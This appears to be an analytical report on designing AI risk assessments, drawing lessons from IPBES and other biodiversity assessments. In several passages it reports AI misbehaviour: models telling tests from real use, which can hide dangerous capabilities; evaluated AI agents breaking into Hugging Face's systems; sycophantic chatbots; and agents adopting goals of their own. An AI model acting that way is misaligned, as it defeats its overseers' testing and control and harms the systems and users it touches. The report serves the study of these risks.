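# Designing periodic scientific assessments of advanced AI risks: lessons from biodiversity assessment

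## What a scientific assessment is, and which bodies make them

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing evidence, meant to answer decision-makers' questions. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reported on the climate since 1990. Scientists and governments have run similar assessments of ecosystems and of biodiversity, the variety of living things, since the mid-1990s. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, which led to the International AI Safety Report. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel).

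Anyone who organises such an assessment must decide what to cover, who writes it, which outside interests disqualify an author, what to do when experts disagree, how to express uncertainty, how close to come to giving advice, and how often to publish. Biodiversity assessors have argued about these questions for thirty years and have produced rulebooks, data and some well-documented disputes. The AI assessments are new enough that their organisers can still draw on this material.

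The clearest definition of a scientific assessment is in the guide that the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES, 2018) wrote for its own authors. Assessment authors collect peer-reviewed papers, "grey" literature (reports that never went through a journal) and the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, then synthesise, analyse and judge this material. They do no new primary research, although they may re-analyse data or models to answer a specific question. They report what is uncertain as well as what is known. Their findings should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning they inform a choice, including the effects of the options, without recommending one.

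Judgement is the part of a scientific assessment that an official cannot easily get elsewhere. Studies of a current policy question tend to use different methods, measure slightly different things and disagree, so someone has to work out what they show together and how far to trust that conclusion.

### Assessments and their neighbours

Several other kinds of work resemble a scientific assessment. One question helps to tell them apart: do AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

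In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is an assessment finding because they weighed other people's experiments and told governments what the results mean for pre-release testing, a safeguard governments rely on.

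Model evaluations are experiments in which researchers put a particular system through a set of tasks and record what it does. For instance, they might give it the same dangerous request twice, once as an obvious test and once as an ordinary customer's message, and compare the answers. This produces new evidence about that model in that set-up. It does not by itself show whether the finding will hold for next year's models or should worry a regulator.

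A literature review summarizes the published work on a question. Its author chooses the papers, the angle and the readership, and it needs neither a government request nor a conclusion. A systematic review is stricter. The reviewers fix the question, the search terms and the rules for including a study before they start, so that another team could repeat the search and find the same papers. Medical researchers use this method to pool drug trials. It works best when many studies have measured nearly the same thing, which is rare in tests of AI models because the models change every few months and different laboratories build different tests. Assessors can use systematic reviews, but they must also answer decision-makers' questions that no such review covers.

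Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly compilation of data on AI research, investment, benchmark scores, policy and public opinion. Its editors choose and check the figures and add some commentary. Such a compilation can show that scores on a safety benchmark went up. An assessor would also have to judge, for example, whether the models had recognised the benchmark, and so whether the rise means anything.

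Governments can use a scientific assessment to judge how serious a problem is, while a research agenda helps funders decide what to pay for next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries thought most worth studying, after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One of its priorities is developing evaluations that still work on models that can recognise a test. Casper and Mindermann call the document an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report, and the two share many contributors. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, sat on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper belonged to the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition, and Sören Mindermann advised Bengio while the team planned it.

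The line between assessing research and doing it is not always clear. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wanted more specific scenarios and forecasts than before, so they drew on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. This still fits the definition of an assessment because other people did the research, though a team that keeps finding gaps in the evidence might be tempted to fill them itself.

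### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

People who study assessments mostly judge them by their credibility, salience and legitimacy, three qualities that David Cash and colleagues (2003) set out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*. An assessment is credible if its scientific evidence and arguments are adequate. It is salient if it is relevant to what decision-makers need to know, at the time they need to know it. It is legitimate if the people who produced it respected the differing values of those it affects, kept bias out of the process and gave opposing views a fair hearing.

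Ronald Mitchell and colleagues (2006) applied the same three qualities to a set of case studies in *Global Environmental Assessments*. They argued that an assessment has influence when its potential users believe it has all three. Users can judge the same assessment differently. An atmospheric chemist may find a chapter credible because of its references, while an official in a poor country may see no authors from the region and doubt both the chapter's fairness and its grasp of local conditions.

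IPBES has written all three into its rules, using "relevance" instead of salience. Governments and other stakeholders help start, scope, review and adopt each report. The group of experts must be balanced by discipline, region and gender, and its work must be open and independently peer reviewed. The experts must present the range of available views without bias and state the level of confidence in each finding.

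Credibility, legitimacy and salience are hard to achieve together, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is the usual example. The United Nations Environment Programme commissioned it, and scientists ran it as a scientific project. Hundreds of them wrote and reviewed a volume of more than 1,100 pages. Its obvious users were the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty opened for signature at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. But those governments had not asked for the assessment or set its questions, and they had no say in accepting the result. By most accounts they made little use of it. Independence from governments was a large part of the assessment's claim to credibility, but it reduced the assessment's legitimacy and, to some extent, its salience.

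The obvious remedy is to bring governments in, but this carries the opposite risk, that scientists start to look for signs of political influence in the text. In June 2026, Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, made the same point about the UN Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke called the relation between science and policy a "fragile equilibrium", in which governments need assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. Oweke cited climate change and biodiversity as precedents.

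### From the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment to IPBES

The next global effort on biodiversity was the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, whose organisers could draw on the experience of 1995. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for it in 2000, work began in 2001, and about 1,360 experts published the main results in 2005. The board that oversaw it included scientists and representatives of several environmental treaties, UN agencies, business, non-governmental organisations and indigenous peoples. Unlike in 1995, the treaties' governments had a voice, through their representatives, but no assembly of governments went through the text.

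The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment did much to make "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature, a common term in policy. It concluded that people were degrading or unsustainably using about 60% of the services it examined. The project then ended, as it had a budget for only one assessment and nobody had the job of repeating it.

Governments spent several years negotiating a permanent successor and founded IPBES in 2012. IPBES says the IPCC and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment inspired it. Its member governments make decisions in the Plenary. Under the Plenary, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversees the science, and the Bureau oversees policy and administration.

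IPBES makes thematic, methodological, regional and global assessments. Thematic assessments cover a topic such as pollinators or land degradation, and methodological ones examine tools such as scenarios and models. Regional assessments cover Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia. The first global assessment, published in 2019, built on them. IPBES also trains people, promotes tools for policymaking and encourages research into the gaps its assessors find. None of the AI bodies has taken on these duties to the same extent.

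### How IPBES makes an assessment

An IPBES assessment begins when a government sends a request, or another organisation sends a suggestion, to the secretariat at least six months before a session of the Plenary. The proposer must explain why the matter is urgent, which policies an assessment would serve, whether there is enough literature and expertise, what earlier efforts left undone, and what money and people the work would need. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel ranks the requests in consultation with the Bureau, and together they make a first estimate of feasibility and cost.

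The Plenary can launch an assessment based on that first look alone, but it usually asks for a detailed scoping document, and the secretariat calls for experts to write it. The document sets out the policy questions, geographic boundaries, assumptions, methods, key datasets, chapter outlines, timetable and budget. Governments and other stakeholders may comment on a draft, and the Plenary then examines the final version paragraph by paragraph. It can approve the assessment, approve it but postpone the work, ask for further scoping or reject it. The assessment's authors are chosen only after governments have settled the questions.

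Next the chair of IPBES calls for nominations, and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the authors under rules about balance. All the authors volunteer their time. Two or sometimes three co-chairs oversee the whole report, which takes 25 to 30% of their working time. Coordinating lead authors each take charge of a chapter (20% of their time), and lead authors write its sections (15%). They can bring in contributing authors for a particular passage or graph, and early-career researchers join the chapter teams as fellows, each with a mentor. A small technical support unit, which a partner institution normally hosts, handles meetings, references and formatting.

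The authors then write the report in several drafts. At their first meeting they turn the scoping document into an annotated outline, which they expand into a "zero-order" draft, about 70% finished text with bullet points marking what is missing. The co-chairs, the coordinating lead authors and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel check this draft for gaps and overlaps. The next version, the first-order draft, is complete and is the first that outsiders see.

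Two rounds of external review follow. In the first, experts have six to eight weeks to comment on the chapters. Most reviewers volunteer by registering on the IPBES website, though the assessment's managers also invite people they think suitable. At their second meeting, the authors go through the comments with the review editors, generally two per chapter. The review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. They do not draft text, and the authors remain responsible for the wording of their chapters.

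For the second round, the authors send out revised chapters and a full draft of the summary for policymakers, a short document of key messages that many officials will read instead of the chapters. Governments now join the experts in reviewing the text. The review lasts eight weeks, and each government submits one integrated set of comments through an official contact point. The authors then meet a third time to address the comments. They deliver the final drafts twelve weeks before the Plenary session, which leaves time to translate the summary into the six official UN languages and for governments to submit final comments.

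At the session, the Plenary approves the summary, which under IPBES rules means that delegates agree on each line. It also accepts the chapters, which means that delegates consider them a comprehensive and balanced account of their subject but have not gone through them line by line. Afterwards IPBES posts the review comments and the authors' replies online, so anyone can check how the authors handled a particular objection.

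Most IPBES assessments take three years from the call for authors to the Plenary. The pollinator assessment, which IPBES fast-tracked, went from the Plenary's go-ahead in December 2013 to acceptance in February 2016. IPBES based its 2018 description of the process on its first work programme and warned that the Plenary might later adjust some of the steps.

### The International AI Safety Report

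The International AI Safety Report has a much lighter institutional structure. The governments at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The British government took on the job and, according to its notice on the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, the date of PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The three versions appeared shortly before the international AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi respectively.

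The team also published two shorter "key updates" between the two editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November 2025 in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read the early drafts, and the team then sent a consolidated draft to three more groups of reviewers. The first was the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The second was a group of senior researchers who advise the project. The third came from companies and civil society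 organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build the systems being assessed. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

Nobody outside the team has to agree to the result, so the process has no equivalent of the IPBES Plenary. The Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio as chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Governments influence the report through their nominees' comments and through practical support. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, share the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

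### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has the formal mandate that the International AI Safety Report lacks. A UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and governments took up the idea that year in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the resolution requires an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The members may also write thematic briefs on issues that concern them, and may update the General Assembly on their work up to twice a year. The Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution, as a forum of all member states where the Panel presents its annual report.

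More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their three-year term runs until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

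The members released their first publication, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that meeting and in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven headings for the findings: the science of AI; its uses in society; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual and cultural flourishing; and governance. The next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

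The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have final authority over its reports. The panel (2026) says it had full discretion over what went into the preliminary report, which it presents as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. A secretariat under the UN's technology envoy supports the panel but does not direct the science, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Governments founded the panel and chose its members through the General Assembly, but they do not vote on its text.

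Since September the UN Panel has issued two thematic briefs. The members released the first, as an "advance unedited version", on 21 September 2026, while heads of government were gathering in New York. It covers one incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control. Although a brief on one incident is close to an accident investigation, this one still fits the definition of an assessment, because the members compared the incident with the wider research on misaligned agents and distinguished what it shows from what might happen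 later, without predicting a severe loss of control.

The second brief came out in November 2026, just before a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. It covers how countries can build the capacity to use AI. The members found that developing frontier models, the most capable ones, is only one way to do this. Countries can also use existing systems or adapt openly available models, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. Whichever way they choose, the results depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, also reports a safety finding that users can get round a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

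| Body | Founder | Final authority over the text | Cycle | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Biodiversity Assessment | UN Environment Programme | The scientists in charge | Once | One volume (1995) |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | UN Secretary-General's call, with several environmental treaties | A board of treaty bodies, UN agencies, scientists and other groups | Once | Technical volumes and syntheses (2005) |
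| IPBES | Governments (2012) | The Plenary for the summary; the authors for the chapters, which the Plenary accepts | About three years for each assessment | Global, regional, thematic and methodological assessments |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, after the Bletchley summit (2023) | The chair | Roughly yearly | Interim version (May 2024); editions of January 2025 and February 2026; two key updates (October and November 2025) |
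| UN Panel | UN General Assembly (2025) | The 40 members | Yearly, with briefs in between | Preliminary report (July 2026); thematic briefs (September and November 2026) |

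## Scope and the joining of different kinds of knowledge

An integrative assessment combines several disciplines, regions and kinds of knowledge in one judgement. This takes more than collecting chapters by different specialists in one volume, as a passage on jobs in the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that one technology can have different results under different institutions. It may be right, but the American figure covers one young age group and the panel gives no age group for the Danish data, so some of the gap may come from whom the researchers counted.

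To join findings like these, assessors need a shared framework that sets out what affects what, so that an economist and a sociologist can tell when they are describing the same link. They need common terms, or at least a note wherever two studies use one word for different things. They also need a rule for weighing different kinds of evidence, because there is no obvious way to combine payroll records, a laboratory test and a nurse's account of a bad translation.

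### The IPBES conceptual framework

IPBES agreed on its conceptual framework before it assessed anything. The Plenary adopted the framework in December 2013. Hundreds of experts had worked on it for two years, according to Inter Press Service's *A "Rosetta Stone" for Conducting Biodiversity Assessments*. Sandra Díaz and colleagues (2015) presented it to scientists in *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* and in a shorter article that compared it to the Rosetta Stone.

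The pollinator assessment shows how the framework's six elements connect. "Nature" includes the wild bees and the plants they visit. "Nature's benefits to people" include the crops that bees pollinate. Most benefits also need "anthropogenic assets", such as hives, tools and know-how. "Direct drivers", such as pesticides and habitat loss, change nature. Behind them are "indirect drivers", the institutions, laws and economic policies that lead a farmer to spray or a government to protect a meadow, so an author who writes about pesticides also has to consider farm policy. The last element is a "good quality of life", which people in different cultures understand differently.

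Each element has a label broad enough for several vocabularies. Under "nature", scientists can write about ecosystems and some indigenous peoples about Mother Earth. Díaz and colleagues admitted struggling to find single words that respected such different views. The choice of words was also political. Maud Borie and Mike Hulme (2015), in *Framing Global Biodiversity*, traced how Bolivian delegates objected to "ecosystem services" and pressed for Mother Earth to be included in the framework.

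The Rosetta Stone comparison is slightly overstated. The stone has the same decree in three scripts, whereas people who speak of Mother Earth and people who speak of ecosystems may disagree about what nature is. The framework lets authors group both kinds of evidence under one heading, but it cannot make the two ideas equivalent.

### Indigenous and local knowledge

Indigenous and local knowledge is what communities know about their surroundings through long experience, along with the related practices and beliefs. Communities pass it down through generations and revise it as conditions change. Much of it is unpublished, so a literature search misses it.

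IPBES worked out its procedure for using indigenous and local knowledge during its first assessments, and the Plenary approved a general approach in 2017. Holders of this knowledge help to frame the questions. Authors search for written sources, call for contributions and hold dialogue workshops, and they ask communities for consent before using what they learn. Community members comment on drafts, and the authors should bring the results back to them. For the pollinator assessment, IPBES held a workshop in Panama in December 2014, and UNESCO published the proceedings. Because an assessment does no new primary research, the authors needed these published proceedings to cite what participants had told them, and readers could check the citations.

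Maria Tengö and colleagues (2014) proposed a rule for weighing such evidence, the "multiple evidence base" approach. The people who work with each kind of knowledge judge it by their own standards, rather than scientists judging all of it, and the assessors then set the results side by side. Agreement strengthens a finding, but differences are also worth reporting, since a satellite and a herder may be picking up different things.

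For example, the 2019 global assessment found that nature was generally declining more slowly on indigenous peoples' land than elsewhere, but also that 72% of the indicators used by indigenous peoples and local communities themselves showed deterioration. Without those indicators, a reader might have concluded that things were going well there. The rule helps less when two sources contradict each other about the same fact, because assessors still have to decide how far to trust each.

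### "Nature's contributions to people"

The framework's vocabulary soon caused a dispute. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had made "ecosystem services" the standard term, and IPBES has the words in its name. But in *Assessing Nature's Contributions to People*, Díaz and colleagues (2018) defended a new term, "nature's contributions to people", which replaced "nature's benefits to people" in the framework and competed with "ecosystem services" outside it.

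Díaz and colleagues argued that ecologists and economists had dominated research on ecosystem services, and that social scientists and indigenous peoples had too little say. Their term "contributions" includes negative ones, such as diseases and crop pests. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had made culture one category of service among several, but they treated it as part of all of them. Food, for instance, is both nutrition and part of people's identity. They proposed 18 categories for comparing places, and allowed authors to use a community's own categories when writing about it.

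Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and colleagues (2018) argued in *Ecosystem Services Are Nature's Contributions to People* that the field of ecosystem services already had room for what the new term offered. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why the journal would have rejected Díaz and colleagues' paper. There was also a worry that changing the term could confuse officials, because governments had begun to build maps, accounts and policies around ecosystem services. Díaz and colleagues replied that their term covered more than the old one.

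In *Disentangling "Ecosystem Services" and "Nature's Contributions to People"* (2019), Andrew Kadykalo and colleagues later compared the claims with the literature. The critics were right about several of them, because researchers on ecosystem services had already worked on culture, nature's harmful effects and indigenous knowledge. Other ideas, such as making room for a community's own categories, were newer.

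The dispute is fairly strong evidence that no framework is neutral. The term "services" makes it easy to record what people could price and harder to record a sacred grove. "Contributions" helps with the grove, but it still separates nature from people, which some indigenous traditions do not. A framework with a slant can still be useful if its authors explain their choices. The 2019 global assessment used the 18 categories to show that 14 had declined since 1970, and an official who prefers "services" can translate most of that finding back into the older term.

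### What the AI assessments cover

Neither AI assessment has a framework like this. The closest is a diagram in the UN Panel's preliminary report, which runs from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes, but the Panel applies it only to the economy. Otherwise both teams work from lists of headings, and the lists differ. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while the UN Panel uses its seven domains. For example, Bengio and colleagues put sexual deepfakes under criminal activity, while the UN Panel puts them under human rights and child safety.

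The assessments differ more in scope than in their headings. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues still covered general-purpose AI but narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio said they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high and because the UN Panel would examine the broader concerns.

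The narrower scope leaves room for detail, with seven pages on biological and chemical risks and eight on loss of control. But a regulator concerned with a single-purpose system, such as one that screens job applicants, will need another source. A minister who wants to weigh a technology's risks against its benefits will too, because Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits but do not assess them.

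The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to cover both risks and benefits. An assessment that covered only one would miss part of the evidence, as in an experiment the Panel describes with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than pupils without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had it, while the guided system largely avoided this harm.

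Covering so many topics leaves less room for each, though. Science, health, education and agriculture share two pages of findings in the preliminary report, and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals to make biological weapons gets a few sentences. The thematic briefs can fill some of these gaps. The September brief covered loss of control in much more depth than the July report had, and the panel plans others on the environment and child safety.

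Dividing the work between two bodies can also leave a subject covered by neither, as seems to have happened with copyright. Bengio's team dropped it. The UN Panel picked up bias, privacy and the environment, but mentions copyright only twice in passing, as a legal uncertainty that may deter investors and in a list of open questions. A published table showing which body covers which subject would have exposed the gap.

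### The military exclusion

Governments also barred the UN Panel from military AI, and the limit became stricter during negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. By June 2025, the third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, also applied it to the panel's activities, and the final text kept this wording.

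The UN General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes the civilian domain in turn. This separation probably made agreement easier, since countries with large military programmes had less to fear from the panel. But the division is less clear in practice, because a hospital, a criminal and an army can all use the same model.

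The line between military and civilian risks is hard to draw for biological weapons. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers misuse by non-state actors but treats chemical and biological risks as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". The scientific question of how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise is nearly the same for military and non-state users. The difference is who uses the model, and an assessor often cannot know that in advance.

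Cyberattacks are even harder to classify as civilian or military. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It notes that attackers, some of whom work for states, can use the same skill as defenders. Bengio and colleagues, whose scope is not limited to non-military matters, could report that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. In its September brief, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that diplomats normally use for keeping the peace between states. The panel drew this suggestion from a civilian accident, and its scope does not allow it to examine what would happen if an army's AI agents behaved the same way.

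The panel could partly fix this within its present mandate by assessing what civilian models can do, regardless of who might use them, and stating where it has left out a military consequence. The preliminary report ends with a short, general warning about such omissions, but the warning would be more useful beside each finding it affects.

### Who is missing from the definition of AI?

The nearest AI counterpart to the dispute over ecosystem services began two weeks after the preliminary report came out. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), a researcher on AI and the humanities, objected to the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compared it with three earlier definitions and found that the people who make AI had gradually disappeared from the definitions.

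| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | None mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

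Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere" and argues that policymakers who adopt a definition with no people in it will ask what AI does but forget to ask who built it that way. Dahlke (2024) had already argued in *A.I. go by many names* that common definitions focus on technical properties and neglect the social purpose of AI.

Salvaggio is right that the definition leaves out developers, objectives and design. Some of the panel's sentences have the same fault. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations, although companies trained those chatbots on human ratings and then released them. Salvaggio is also nearly right that the panel ignores the people who label training data. The panel mentions annotation once more, in a list of subjects that need further investigation, but does not discuss pay or working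 conditions.

The report repeatedly discusses the people responsible for AI, contrary to the wider charge that they are "effectively absent from the report". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, so many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Its members write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and they want legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Salvaggio quotes one sensible sentence about design decisions from page 38 as though it were an exception, but the report contains many like it. The panel also explains that models may have memorised benchmark answers, that many tests have become too easy and that a model may detect that it is being tested, so the criticism that it leans on benchmarks without admitting their limits is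 wrong.

A deeper disagreement concerns behaviour that nobody asked for. Salvaggio says the panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, but behaviour can be both. A drug company is responsible for a side effect it never intended, and an AI company can be in the same position. The OECD dropped "human-defined" partly because systems can pick up objectives that no one wrote down. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both blamed neglected security practices and current training methods and warned that such training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

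The objection therefore applies to the definition but not to most of the report. It still matters, because officials are more likely to copy a definition into a law than a sentence from page 38. Johnson (2026), in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*, reported on a debate about legal responsibility at the first Global Dialogue, where panel member Sonia Livingstone presented evidence on sexual deepfakes of children. Someone built the tools that make those images, and others distribute and use them. The panel could fix its definition by adding a sentence saying that people and companies choose a system's data, training objectives and uses. A framework modelled on the IPBES one would do more, because it would make institutions and their decisions a separate element that every author has to consider.

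### What would count as local knowledge about AI?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that its evidence is lopsided, with studies of AI's effects coming mostly from high-income, English-language settings and economic studies favouring large firms and formal work. Policy based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Regional balance among authors helps, but authors from less-studied regions can still cite only the research that exists.

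Speakers of under-served languages have the clearest claim to be the AI equivalent of local knowledge-holders. Tigrinya, for example, has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A nurse fluent in Tigrinya would immediately spot these errors, which an English-language benchmark would never detect. In the panel's November brief, according to UNIN, members recommend test sets made with native speakers. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that they also advise testing models on local languages, including dialects, before using them in public services.

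Workers also have relevant knowledge, but little of it reaches a journal, and some stays inside companies that have reasons to keep it private. The panel warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and finds it especially acute in layoffs that companies attribute to AI. The people who did those jobs, or who now correct the software's output, could often say whether the software took over the work. Incident responders, the engineers who detect and contain a breach, know how an AI agent got in, which alarms failed to go off and what stopped it.

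The comparison with indigenous knowledge has limits. A community that has managed a forest for centuries has had time to test what it knows, whereas most people have used chatbots for less than four years. Call-centre workers are also not a people with collective rights over their knowledge. The IPBES procedure therefore suits AI assessment better than the deference given to indigenous knowledge does, though it needs a slightly different rule for weighing evidence. A user's account can establish that a failure happens and how it harms the person affected, but assessors need a test or a survey to learn how often it happens.

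One of the two ways to collect such evidence is for national bodies to assess AI risks in their own countries and for the International Scientific Panel on AI to combine the results. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of United Nations University suggested this in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. National bodies know local conditions, but the quality of their reports would vary, and the countries with the least evidence may also have the fewest people to write reports.

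The other way is to copy the Panama workshop. Governments limited the panel to existing research, though they let it consult outside experts informally. The panel therefore cannot rely much on a nurse's experience until someone has written it down. A university or UN agency could bring together Tigrinya-speaking nurses, patients and translators and publish what they report. The panel could then cite the proceedings without a change to its mandate.

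## Selecting the authors

An assessment consists largely of its authors' judgements, so whoever selects the authors strongly influences the findings. The selectors need authors who know the research well enough to tell a strong study from a weak one. They also need authors who interpret the same evidence differently, so that they have to debate their differences before publication. Finally, they need some authors from the regions and groups that will live with the consequences.

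A team of a hundred can cover the expertise, views and countries that an assessment needs, but a team of four usually cannot. Suppose a chapter on whether people could lose control of AI agents has four places. The four candidates with the strongest publications all run experiments on misbehaving models, work in London or California, and expect the problem to get worse. The selectors replace one of them with a researcher who thinks such experiments exaggerate the danger. The team now includes opposing views, but it has lost the person who knew most about monitoring agents. It also has no one from a country that buys all its AI systems from abroad, so the selectors give another place to a Kenyan engineer who runs such systems for public hospitals and knows what happens when a foreign supplier's software fails. This leaves two people to assess most of the technical literature.

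The selectors could save a place by choosing one person who meets several criteria, such as a Kenyan sceptic who runs experiments, but that person would have to represent both a continent and a school of thought. Nationality is also a poor guide to opinion, because a Kenyan who trained in the same Californian laboratory as the other authors may share all their views.

Selectors can rank competing aims. When the European Union appointed its own panel of AI experts, the selectors preferred the under-represented gender among equally qualified candidates, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. This keeps expertise first, but it improves gender balance only when candidates are equally qualified.

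### How IPBES chooses its authors

The call for nominations lists the disciplines the chapters need, and a government or organisation must nominate each candidate. According to IPBES's guide, candidates fill in an online form, attach a CV and a declaration of interests, and name their nominator, who must then approve the application. Governments give their approval through a national focal point, usually an official in a ministry for the environment, research or development. The nominating organisations, which IPBES calls "stakeholders", are mostly scientific bodies and centres of expertise, including expertise in indigenous and local knowledge.

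The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which has 25 members drawn equally from the five UN regions, selects the authors and review editors from these nominations. Under IPBES rules, at most 20% of those selected may come from stakeholders' lists, and governments nominate the rest. The cap was a compromise, because in 2013 some governments wanted full control over nominations and others wanted a completely open process.

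The selectors should balance the authors by discipline, region and gender, and include a range of views, different knowledge systems and people from developing countries. The rules do not rank these criteria or set numbers for them, but the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has to tell the Plenary how it made the selection and how far it met the criteria.

If gaps remain, the co-chairs and coordinating lead authors can look for people to fill them, and a government or organisation then nominates the people they find. The selectors were already doing this informally when the Plenary made it a procedure in 2016. They had struggled to find Eastern Europeans, social scientists, policy practitioners and holders of indigenous and local knowledge. Members of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel can become authors only if they give up their seats first.

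The working time that IPBES expects sounds modest as a percentage. Over a three-year assessment, it adds up to months of unpaid full-time work.

| Role | Who selects | Main task | Time over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chair | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Oversees the whole report and its summary | 9 to 11 months |
| Coordinating lead author | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Runs a chapter | About 7 months |
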